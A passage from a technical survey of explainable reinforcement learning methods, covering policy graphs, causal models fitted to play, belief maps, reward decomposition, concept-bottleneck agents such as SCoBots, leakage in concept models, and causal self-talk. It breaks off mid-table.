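Rudin points out that a copy of a model may make nearly identical predictions while using completely different features. For example, the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. In principle, one could test this by changing a defendant's recorded race and keeping everything else the same. The linear model's prediction would change, but the COMPAS score would change only if COMPAS used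 race.

The dilemma also depends on Rudin's definition of an explanation as a stand-in for the whole model. It does not always apply to narrower explanations. For example, in the experiments on the maze game Amidar, altering the displayed score lowered the agent's reward. That result can be stated accurately even though it leaves most of the agent unexplained. Rudin would prefer a more modest name for stand-in models, such as "summaries of predictions".

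### Graphs of observed behavior

A policy graph is one way to summarize an agent's behavior. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for analysts who have no access to the agent's program or reward. The analyst chooses simple descriptions of a situation, such as "the agent is holding an onion" or "the agent is next to a pot", and counts what the agent does whenever they apply. If the agent puts the onion in the pot on 45 of the 50 occasions when both apply, the graph records a probability of 0.9 for that action. It also records how often each new situation follows. The analyst can then propose a goal, such as delivering soup, and calculate how well the agent's behavior fits the intention to reach it.

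These counts are observational, even when analysts use them to answer a "why" question, so they can suggest the wrong cause. Take the agent in the T-shaped maze that chose its turns by the type of floor. Suppose an analyst watched it only in mazes like those it had trained in, and described each situation by the side the pill was on. The graph would show the agent going left almost every time the pill was on the left, and the analyst would naturally explain a left turn by the pill. Recording the floor as well would not help, because the floor and the pill always changed together in those mazes.

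Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also describe earlier work that used a policy graph as an agent. This surrogate agent looks up its current situation in the graph and chooses an action using the probabilities there. It behaved comparably to the original agent, and its policy could be inspected.

A readable surrogate that replaces the original agent is transparent about its own decisions. This helps someone deciding which agent to deploy. It is much less help to an investigator who wants to know why the original agent caused an accident, because the surrogate did not make the decision that led to it.

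### Causal models fitted to play

A causal model seems better suited to "why" questions than a decision tree or a table of counts, because its arrows are meant to represent causes. For a causal test, it matters whether those arrows describe the agent's computation or the game it plays.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced action influence models. A person first draws a graph of which variables affect which, and labels each arrow with an action. The graph for a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II had nine variables and four actions. Workers affect the number of supply depots through the action "build supply depot". Depots and barracks affect army size through another action, and the army destroys enemy units and buildings, which brings reward.

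While the agent trains, a separate program uses stored records of play to fit an equation for each arrow. If the agent has just built a depot, the program updates only the equation for depots. But the agent never uses these equations, so here too the explanation has no causal effect on its decisions.

The method explains an action by following the arrows from that action to the reward, and explains why the agent did not do something else by comparing two such chains. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and builds another instead of barracks. The method calculates that barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had three depots, and explains that the agent built the depot to have more of them and so eventually destroy more of the enemy.

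Madumal and colleagues tested the models by using them to predict agents' next actions in six environments. Accuracy was highest in StarCraft II, at 94.7% with four actions to choose from. It was 86.0% for balancing a pole with two actions and 56.9% for a walking robot with continuous movements, which the method cannot represent properly. The published results include no simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common action, so it is hard to judge how good the middling scores are.

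They also ran a study with 120 participants, divided evenly into four groups. Participants watched clips of the StarCraft II agent and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. One group received short causal explanations, another received detailed ones, a third was told which variables were relevant to each action, and the fourth received no explanation. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a participant who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

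| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Short causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The short causal explanations had a statistically significant advantage over no explanation (p = 0.006) and over lists of relevant variables (p = 0.034), while the advantage of the detailed causal explanations was not significant. Participants also rated the short causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the lists, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust.

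This is fair evidence that causal explanations help people anticipate an agent, but not that they describe the agent's reasons. A participant who understood the game better could make better predictions about any competent player. Madumal and colleagues present their model as an approximation of the environment, and its arrows would be much the same whoever was playing, since barracks allow any player to train soldiers. Going from "depots lead to victory" to "the agent built a depot in order to win" assumes that the agent chooses its actions for those effects.

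The explanation does imply a prediction about the agent. If the agent passed over barracks because it had one depot instead of three, then giving it two more should make it build barracks. An experimenter could test this by editing the game. Madumal and colleagues compared their models with undisturbed play, so they did not test their explanations this way.

### Arrows that mix the game and the player

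*CausalXRL* dispenses with the hand-drawn graph. Its developers demonstrate it on MicroRTS, a small strategy game played on a grid of 16 by 16 squares, where 27 features describe each square. Experts replace these 6,912 numbers with a short list of counts, such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy units. The program then goes through every ordered pair of variables:

1. It trains a regression model to predict the next change in one variable from the current values of the others.
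2. It sets the possible cause to a high and then to a low value in the model, keeping the remaining variables fixed.
3. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the resulting differences fall on the same side of zero.

The changes in step 2 take place inside the regression model, not in the game or the agent. They match the effects of real interventions only if no unrecorded variable influences both the cause and the effect. For this reason, the developers added elapsed game time to the list. Without it, two things that usually happen at the same stage of a game might appear to cause each other.

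One of the learned arrows runs from blue barracks to blue light units. It reflects both a rule of the game, that light units come from barracks, and the agent's habit of building them. If the agent never built light units, the arrow would be missing even under the same rules. The developers' slides for *CausalXRL* describe the graph as showing how the agent's behavior influences the environment. The paper states that the graphs are surrogates for the policy's behavior and do not recover its "internal reasoning or neural computations".

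In one case the graph indicated that more blue heavy units would reduce the number of red ones. The developers simulated this change, and a blue heavy unit later destroyed a red one. This was a real intervention, unlike those inside the regression model, but it tested a causal link in combat. The result would have been the same if the agent had been building heavy units for some unrelated reason.

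The developers also tested how well the model predicts an agent's actions, and here the arrows do concern the agent, because they lead from features of the state to the action. They used records of 200 episodes in each environment and compared the model's accuracy with that of two ordinary predictors:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
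| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The test covered only moments where the model had found a cause for the action, so the figures don't describe its accuracy over a whole game. Like the accuracy of any surrogate, they also measure agreement with undisturbed behavior. Still, an arrow from a feature to an action gives experimenters a hypothesis to test. In CartPole, for example, the agent's whole input is four numbers, so an experimenter could change one and watch how the trained agent responds.

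In a small study of whether the graphs were useful, eight experienced strategy game players predicted what would happen next in some situations with a graph and in others without one. They were right in all eight cases with the graph and in four of eight without it. If the 16 answers were independent, all four mistakes would fall in the cases without the graph by chance about 4% of the time, but the same people answered under both conditions. The developers call the study exploratory. One expert reported that the direction of the links gave more confidence in predicting the agent's next moves. The graph does not justify similar confidence about the agent's internal reasons, which it was not meant to represent.

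### What the agent expected to happen

The belief maps of Yau and colleagues are more closely connected to the agent, because the updates used to learn the agent's values also fill in the map. Yau and colleagues argue that some such record is necessary, based on their theorem about equally good policies, which uses a chain with two routes worth 2 each.

Adding rewards to that chain shows what the value estimates leave out. From the start, the only action is "go", which leads to a fork and gives no reward. The upper route gives a reward of 1 at the fork and 1 at the next step, while the lower route gives 0 at the fork and 2 at the next step. The last two columns of the table give the expected number of visits to each step after "go", depending on which route the agent learned to prefer.

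| Step | Reward | Q-value | Visits, upper route | Visits, lower route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork, up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper path, continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fork, down | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower path, continue | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The Q-values are the same in either case. Multiplying visits by rewards gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for the upper route and 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 for the lower one.

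An analyst who has the full table of Q-values and knows where each action leads can learn more than the theorem suggests, by tracing what follows from each action and discarding any route with a lower value. In this example, two routes remain, with equal values at the fork. The theorem holds because the Q-values cannot break this tie. But the agent's program must break it somehow, perhaps by taking the first action on its list, and anyone who can read that rule or run the agent can find out which route it takes. Without a tie, the table and the transitions would be enough to work out the agent's path.

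The public reviews from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, include similar doubts. One reviewer read the proof as a single counterexample, which shows only that recovery is not always possible. The same reviewer asked what a belief map offers beyond simulating the agent forward and recording where it goes, which the reviewer called "a pretty easy thing to do".

The blackjack agent that stopped drawing too early suggests an answer, because simulating it with a fair deck would show how often it really went bust, whereas the map showed the risk it expected. An analyst could perhaps get a similar result by fitting a model of the game to the agent's training records, as the reviewer suggested. The conference's summary review of the paper by Yau and colleagues describes this mismatch between expectation and reality as a major underlying assumption and calls for experiments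 to show that it occurs in practice.

The map stays in step with the agent's values because the two have parallel update rules. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, training makes two changes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the step just taken and 0s everywhere else.

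Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 1, everything starts at zero, and the agent takes the upper route twice. The Q-value of going up at the fork is then 1, half its true value. The corresponding row of the map has 0.75 visits to that step and 0.25 to the next. Each step has a reward of 1, so the check gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1. The map and the Q-value are both still wrong, but they match, as they should if the map records what the agent expects.

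Exact agreement requires a large map, with an entry for every pair of steps. An agent with 500 states and six actions has 3,000 Q-values, but its map has nine million entries. Neural networks can approximate the map in larger problems, but exact agreement is then no longer guaranteed. The maps were fuzzier for a neural agent that balanced a pole, and the reviewer asked what they showed beyond the fact that the agent was behaving reasonably.

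The update rules also show why a map made during training does no better in a causal test than a decoder added later. The rule for H depends on Q, because the Q-values determine a\*. But since H does not appear in the rule for Q, editing the map has no effect on what the agent later learns, and it doesn't change the agent's actions either.

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether insights from the maps could be used to alter an agent's behavior, which would be evidence that the maps reveal something true. Changing the training data might provide that evidence, though editing the map can't. For the blackjack agent, an experimenter could add past games until the share of hands that went bust matched a fair deck, retrain the agent, and see whether it now drew another card. If it did, the distorted sample had probably caused its earlier decision not to draw. The experiment doesn't require a belief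 map, although without one the experimenter might not have thought to look at the busts.

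## Agents whose decisions pass through named variables

Editing a belief map has no effect on the agent's actions because the agent doesn't use the map to choose them. Other designs make the agent act on the same variables that a person reads. The simplest of these, reward decomposition, splits the agent's estimate of future reward into named parts. More elaborate designs convert everything on the screen into a list of objects and distances before the agent chooses an action.

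### Adding up named rewards

In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer defends carrots against a burrowing gopher. In the version used by *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. An ordinary agent would receive only the total reward and learn a single value for each action. With reward decomposition, the agent receives the two rewards separately and learns a value Qᵢ for each type of reward i. It then chooses the action with the largest sum:

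Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

a\* = argmax Q(s, a)

Researchers first split rewards this way to speed up learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that each part typically depends on only some features of the game, which makes the part easier to learn. Later work used the parts as explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) draws them as "reward bars", one for each type of reward under each action.

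Suppose the farmer can move left, towards the gopher, or stay and fill a hole, and that the agent has learned these values (the numbers are invented):

| Action | Gopher | Holes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Fill the hole | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The agent moves left. If an experimenter sets the hole value of moving left to zero, the sum for moving left falls to 0.60 and the agent still moves left. If the experimenter instead lowers the gopher value of moving left from 0.60 to 0.40, the sum falls to 0.45 and the agent fills the hole. The choice therefore depends on the reward the agent expects from the gopher.

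The parts add up to the total value only if they are all computed for the same future behavior. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that they add up when they share one policy. If the gopher value were computed as though the farmer would chase the gopher from then on, and the hole value as though he would fill holes, their sum would require him to do both at once. Training avoids this by updating every part using the same next action, the one with the highest total value.

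This also limits what an edit can show. Suppose the experimenter halves the gopher's importance by multiplying its column by 0.5. Moving left is now worth 0.35 and filling the hole 0.45, so the agent fills the hole. But the stored values are still based on the farmer returning to his old priorities on the next step. The edit therefore tests the present decision and doesn't predict how an agent trained with the new priorities would play.

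*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) refines the values further by splitting them into the reward an agent expects at each future step. This can distinguish an agent that expects to hit the gopher immediately from one that expects to hit it much later.

The test's result follows from the arithmetic, however, because the agent is built to act on the sum. The test does not show whether the number labeled "gopher" depends on the gopher. A neural network computes that number from the screen, and this network is as hard to interpret as any other. In the work that introduced causal state distillation, a saliency map for the value of filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. An experimenter could change the displayed score to test whether that value depends on it.

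### Tying each reward to part of the screen

Causal state distillation extends reward decomposition by learning a mask for each type of reward. Each mask hides the parts of the agent's view that are not needed to predict that reward. Training favors masks that keep enough information for the prediction, hide as much as possible, and overlap little with one another.

The method has two versions. In R-Mask, the masks learn to predict rewards, but the agent can still use its full view to act. In Q-Mask, the agent computes each value from the masked view alone, so the masks are on the causal path to its decisions.

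R-Mask produced clearer masks, which followed the farmer and the gopher, but they did not fully account for the agent's decisions. A choice based on the masked view matched the choice based on the full view 84.6% of the time in Gopher and 65.8% in Ms. Pac-Man. Q-Mask cannot have this mismatch, because its agent sees only the masked view. However, its masks were less distinct and sometimes included irrelevant objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, they let through less than 0.1% of the view by the researchers' rough measure, and the agent's best score was 19.8, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask.

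In a small grid game where the researchers knew the true causes, Q-Mask matched them more closely than R-Mask did, so acting on the masks may help an agent learn good ones when the task is simple. In the Atari games, however, putting the masks on the causal path made them harder to interpret.

### From pixels to objects to actions

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from its input and then computes its answer from those concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted this idea to Atari games. Their agents, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), work in stages:

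1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, with each object's type, position, previous position, size and color.
2. Relation functions, which people write in advance, compute quantities such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses an action from these quantities. During training it is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units.
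4. After training, an algorithm called VIPER copies the selector into a decision tree, and the tree plays the game.

The tree replaces the network, so its rules determine the agent's actions, even where it imitates the network imperfectly. In the game Skiing, for example, the published tree steers right in one situation because the signed distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A reader can change that distance to 10 and follow the tree to see which action results.

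Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with ordinary deep agents that learn from pixels. Both trained for 20 million frames with the same algorithm, PPO. For a third group, "guided" SCoBots, people removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. The table gives average game scores.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
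| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 23 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

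The unguided SCoBots are the fairer comparison because they received no extra rewards. They did about as well as the deep agents or better in every game, although both did worse than random play in Skiing. They also trained faster on average (7.5 hours, compared with 10.8), helped by software that supplied the objects' positions.

This is good evidence that readable variables need not make an agent worse after a short training run, but they might still do so after a long one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, PPO agents that learned from pixels for 200 million frames scored 13,525 in Kangaroo and 8,588 in Asterix, far above any SCoBot in the table. In Seaquest they scored only 1,836, less than the guided SCoBots. The two studies used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but in some games the deep agents in the table clearly scored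 far below what deep agents can reach.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and an agent scores by getting it past the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues examined the tree of an unguided SCoBot, they found that it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and seemed largely to ignore the ball.

This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the opponent and the ball. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

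Saliency maps of deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed consistent with sensible play. The maps may have been right to highlight the opponent's paddle, but they gave no sign that an agent might depend on it to locate the ball.

The researchers then hid the opponent while letting it play as usual. The SCoBots and the deep agents both fell to the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible.

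Hiding the opponent makes the screen unfamiliar, which might have caused some of the failure. A second variation avoids this problem. The opponent stays visible but freezes whenever the ball travels towards the agent, so its position no longer shows where the ball is going. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports how six kinds of opaque agent coped:

| Agent | Original Pong | Opponent freezes |
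|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six collapsed. IMPALA's score barely fell, so the shortcut is common among agents trained on Pong but not inevitable.

Delfosse and colleagues take the episode to show the importance of agents with readable concepts. The hypothesis did come from the readable tree, and it concerned a problem they describe as previously unknown in one of the field's most familiar games. But the evidence about the deep agents came entirely from changing the game, so anyone who had thought of hiding the opponent could have found the same dependence without building a SCoBot.

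The tree provides stronger evidence about the SCoBot itself. Its rules determine the action, so a reader can work out what the SCoBot would do if the distance between the paddles were different. This requires some care because several variables describe the opponent. For instance, changing the distance between the paddles without changing the opponent's position gives the tree a combination that could never occur in a game.

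### Removing a concept and training again

To correct the problem, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. It returned the ball with steep vertical shots that were hard for the opponent to catch.

The SCoBots paper describes this as an easy intervention on the agent, but it appears to have involved training a new one, because the paper plots separate learning curves for guided and unguided SCoBots and lists the concepts that each guided agent received in each game. The experiment therefore shows what PPO learns when information about the opponent is missing, not which variables the original agent used.

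The original agent, by contrast, fell to random play when the same information was removed, because it had already learned to rely on the opponent's position. The retrained agent's result shows that the game allows a strategy that doesn't need this information, but it can't show whether the original agent used it.

Guiding an agent through rewards also changes what it learns. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues used the named positions to reward progress towards the joey, and the guided SCoBots completed the level.

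In Skiing, the first extra reward depended on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers added a reward for speed. Named variables made these rewards easy to write and revise, but the researchers had to train the agent with each revision to see its effect.

### When a concept carries something else

Like the third robot's display, a named concept can be on the causal path without accounting for the whole decision. Concept bottlenecks have a subtler form of this problem, which researchers call leakage. The best measurements of leakage come from models that classify images or tables, not from agents.

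Suppose a robot's network estimates the probability that a door is locked, and outputs 0.97 when the robot's battery is full and 0.91 when it is low. A person reads both values as "locked", but the next stage of the network can detect the battery's state from the second decimal place. If the person corrects the estimate to exactly 1, that signal disappears, and the robot may change its route for a reason unrelated to the lock.

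*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that decides whether a digit is odd or even from the concepts "4" and "5", using data that contain neither digit. The true answer for both concepts is always "no", which gives no information about whether the digit is odd or even. The exact probabilities the model assigns to the concepts can still help it decide, presumably because some digits look slightly more like a 4 than others do.

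*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested such models on artificial datasets whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Models that passed on each concept as a probability still reached high accuracy. Rounding each concept to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 0.5, the level of guessing.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, showed how leakage can spoil a causal test. They trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with less pressure to predict the concepts correctly. Both models reached an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and the final task. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared each model's final stage with one trained on true concepts. The model trained with more pressure did as well as this reference, but the other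 model's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower.

An observer could not have told the two models apart by their accuracy, but the final stage of the second had learned to use details of the predicted values that the true values lacked. In Roy and colleagues' terms, the models had similar correlational faithfulness but very different causal faithfulness.

To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much the predicted concept ĉᵢ and the true concept cᵢ reveal about the answer y:

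CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer when the concept is unknown. For example, if the true lock status removes 30% of the uncertainty about a robot's route and the predicted status removes 50%, the score is 0.2. A second score compares how much information the concepts carry about one another. In experiments on eight datasets, the first score's correlation with the loss of accuracy under intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

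A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored 0.0017 for leakage to the answer and 0.0000 for leakage between concepts, the lowest figures in the comparison. It predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts contained no leaked information.

Other designs combine the two routes in a final stage that computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ stands for the concepts and ψ(x) is an unnamed summary of the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing such a model to use only its concepts can make it much worse at its task.

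A model can respond correctly when someone changes a concept and still base much of its decision on something else. Parisini and colleagues warn that good performance under intervention does not rule out leakage. A second way to test for a bypass is to fix all the concepts and change the input. If the decision still changes, some information must be reaching it by another route.

### How much of this applies to SCoBots

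SCoBots are better protected against hidden signals than most concept bottlenecks. Their object extractor does not learn from the game's rewards, and their relation functions are fixed formulas, so training cannot change how the agent computes "height of the opponent" to make it encode something else. Delfosse and colleagues also left out the unnamed channel that some earlier agents with concept bottlenecks had used.

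The protection doesn't extend to correlations in the game itself. Every variable in the tree was accurately named, but the agent used the opponent's true height to infer the ball's height, so it still chose its moves for an unintended reason. The leakage score would be zero, because it measures only information beyond what the true concept contains.

The protection also depends on the object extractor. Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari, which reads positions from the console's memory and makes almost no mistakes. A robot with a camera would probably need a neural network for this stage, and a person could not read how that network identifies a ball. To imitate an imperfect detector, Delfosse and colleagues made OCAtari miss 5% of objects and added errors of about three pixels to the positions. With these errors, agents with neural action selectors learned comparable policies in every game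 except Kangaroo.

That result concerns performance, and it came from selectors that people cannot read. Even with an opaque detector, an experimenter could test the later stages causally by setting the ball's position to a chosen value and checking the resulting action. The experimenter could also compare the detector's output with the ball's actual position. Neither test would explain why the detector made a particular mistake.

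Someone also has to supply the concepts. Delfosse and colleagues give Ms. Pac-Man as an example of a game that their objects and distances do not describe well, because the player has to navigate a maze. A user can write new functions, but first has to know what is missing. Parisini and colleagues found that an incomplete set of concepts is one of the main causes of leakage in models that learn their concepts together with the task. SCoBots avoid that leakage, but they lose whatever the missing concept would have contributed.

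The trees can also be far too large for most people to study in full. Ten objects on the screen form 45 pairs, each pair may have several relations, and a tree that makes ten comparisons before each action can have 1,024 endings. But explaining one decision requires following only ten comparisons, and an experimenter can change a variable and rerun the tree without reading the rest. Large trees mainly make it hard to answer general questions, such as whether the agent ever ignores the ball.

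Relations help keep trees manageable. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the tree agents scored lower in six of the nine games, while the neural agents scored significantly lower only in Seaquest. A neural network can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but a tree that compares one number at a time needs many branches just to approximate it.

### Readable agents in altered games

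If named variables lead agents to learn the intended task, those agents should cope with changes that make the game easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested this on 17 Atari games with about 30 variations. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance of all the agents, at 20%. In a test of 15 games with one variation each, their performance fell by less than 30% in nine games.

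Agents that received objects instead of pixels were hardly affected by color changes, partly because of their design. An agent whose variables do not include color cannot depend on it, as long as the extractor still recognizes the objects. Here a readable design offers a guarantee that an opaque network does not, because external tests can check only the colors that somebody tries.

Most changes to the way a game played caused large drops in performance, even for agents that received objects as input. More than 120 human volunteers practiced an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and the changed version. Unlike the agents, they scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games.

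One of the clearest failures was in Kangaroo. With the monkeys and falling coconuts removed, the mother can walk safely to her joey, but six kinds of opaque agent that had scored between 6,244 and 14,269 in the original game now scored 81 at most. One would expect this of agents that had learned to punch monkeys, a habit Delfosse and colleagues also found in their unguided SCoBots.

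## Agents trained to act on their own reports

SCoBots act on objects and distances that someone has to define before training, which is hard when nobody can list everything a task requires. Roy and colleagues at DeepMind instead kept an ordinary network with an unlabeled memory and trained it to act on readable reports about that memory. Their method, causal self-talk, starts from a decoder and tries to add a causal path from the report to the action, which an ordinary decoder lacks.

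### Why feeding the report back is not enough

The obvious repair is to give the decoder's output z to the agent as part of its next input:

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)

Roy and colleagues call this a re-routed decoder. The report can now affect the action, but nothing in training makes the agent depend on it, since the memory m holds the same information. The message can also be less reliable than m, because the agent draws it at random from the decoder's probabilities. If a robot's decoder gives a probability of 0.9 that a door is locked, one message in ten will read "unlocked" although the memory is the same.

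Causal self-talk makes the message useful by taking the memory away. At some moments in training, the program replaces the current memory with the agent's memory from an earlier time s in the same episode, but keeps the current message and the new observation:

m̃ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₛ), with s < t

π̃ₜ₊₁ = h(m̃ₜ₊₁)

Suppose the robot finds the door locked at step 40, and at step 50 the program restores its memory from step 10. The restored memory doesn't show that the door is locked, but the message from step 50 does, so the robot can avoid a wasted trip only by using the message.

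The method also needs a definition of success after such a swap. Roy and colleagues tried three:

1. **Reward.** The agent goes on acting from the restored memory, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn as much reward as possible. This requires live runs.
2. **Memory reconstruction.** The message should let the agent rebuild the memory it would have had. The training penalty is ‖m̃ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖², the squared distance between the two memories.
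3. **Policy distillation.** The agent should choose as it would have chosen without the swap. The penalty is Σ γ(k) · D(πₜ₊ₖ ‖ π̃ₜ₊ₖ), summed over future steps k, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and γ(k) is the weight of each step.

The penalties for memory reconstruction and policy distillation can be computed from recordings of earlier runs, so the agent never has to act with the wrong memory.

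### Four ducks and a false report

The experiment used a simulated 3D building with a central room and four outer rooms that each contain a duck. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". On each trial the agent starts in the central room and receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." It can read a duck's tag by entering the room and looking at the duck. Touching any duck ends the trial, and touching the right one earns a reward. The program shuffles the tags between trials with probability 0.1, so an agent that remembers them can usually go straight to the right room.

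A one-hot report gave a room for each of the four tags, while a language report was a sentence that gave a room for the instructed tag only. For both, Roy and colleagues trained the decoder on the ducks' true locations. They had no record of what the agent believed, so a report reflects its beliefs only to the extent that the memory limits what the decoder can predict.

The restored memory was always the one from the start of the episode (s = 0). In the reward version, the restoration happened with probability 0.03 at each step, or about 150 times in a 5,000-step episode.

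To measure correlational faithfulness, they compared each report with the room the agent visited next, whether or not the right duck was there. For the causal test, they injected a report at the start of each trial that placed the instructed tag in a randomly chosen room, and recorded whether the agent went to that room next. Because there are four rooms, an agent that ignores the report will still match it on a quarter of trials. An agent that follows the report on 60% of trials and ignores it on the rest will therefore visit the named room on 70% of trials.

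With one-hot reports, all three versions of causal self-talk raised this rate substantially above chance, and reward training raised it the most. The re-routed decoder raised it so little that Roy and colleagues elsewhere describe the result as no measurable progress over an ordinary decoder. With language reports, the effects were weaker overall. Reward training still had a strong effect and policy distillation a moderate one, but memory reconstruction had none unless it disrupted the learning of the task itself. Roy and colleagues suggest that language reports did worse because each covers only one tag.

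The problem with memory reconstruction may be that the message has to carry too much information. The agent's memory was a network layer of 512 units, while a one-hot report that assigns one of four rooms to each of four tags can take only 256 forms. Much of what the memory holds, such as what the agent saw a moment ago, may also be irrelevant to which duck the agent should collect.

In a separate control test, the experimenters shuffled the tags on every trial, making the agent's memory of them useless, and injected reports of the true locations. They compared the agent's reward with what it earned without injected reports, both when the tags changed on every trial and when they never changed. The injected reports helped the agents earn reward, and reward training again worked best. The agents could therefore use a report to complete the task, not just to set off towards the room it names.

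### What happens when the memory is intact

Roy and colleagues also had to reset the memory whenever they injected a report, because training always restored the memory from the start of the episode. They list this as a limitation, and it affects what the causal test shows.

One version of the two-door robot acts on its memory m unless m is blank, in which case it acts on the display z.

| Intervention | P(robot goes left) |
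|---|---|
| Set the display to "left", leave the memory alone | 0.5 |
| Set the display to "left", erase the memory | 1 |

A tester who always erased the memory would find the display perfectly causally faithful, even though it has no influence on the robot's normal decisions. The duck experiment shows that a report can replace the agent's memory, but it is weaker evidence that the report affects decisions when the memory is intact, as it normally would be when a user reads the report.

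Restoring more recent memories during training might help, because the agent would then have to combine the report with what it still remembers. Roy and colleagues propose this for more complex tasks, where the report would also no longer have to contain everything relevant to the agent's behavior. An agent with a blank memory needs such a complete report, which is feasible for the locations of four ducks but not for most of what a household robot would need to know.

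They also caution that reward training may have done well because of the task. In the duck game, an accurate report is also the most profitable one, which may not be true in other tasks. Policy distillation has an advantage here because it trains the report to reproduce what the agent would actually have done. All three versions need data with true labels for the decoder, and the experiment did not establish how well the reports work in situations without such labels. The reports also cover only the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, whereas a full answer to "why did you do that?" might include its goals and plans.

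### Training a network to match a causal model

Roy and colleagues compare their method to interchange intervention training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this technique for neural networks in general. A person first writes a causal model of how the task should be solved and assigns each of its variables to a group of units in the network. Training then swaps internal values between two inputs and penalizes the network if its output differs from the causal model's output after the same swap.

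Their smallest example is a network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden units, with these values:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
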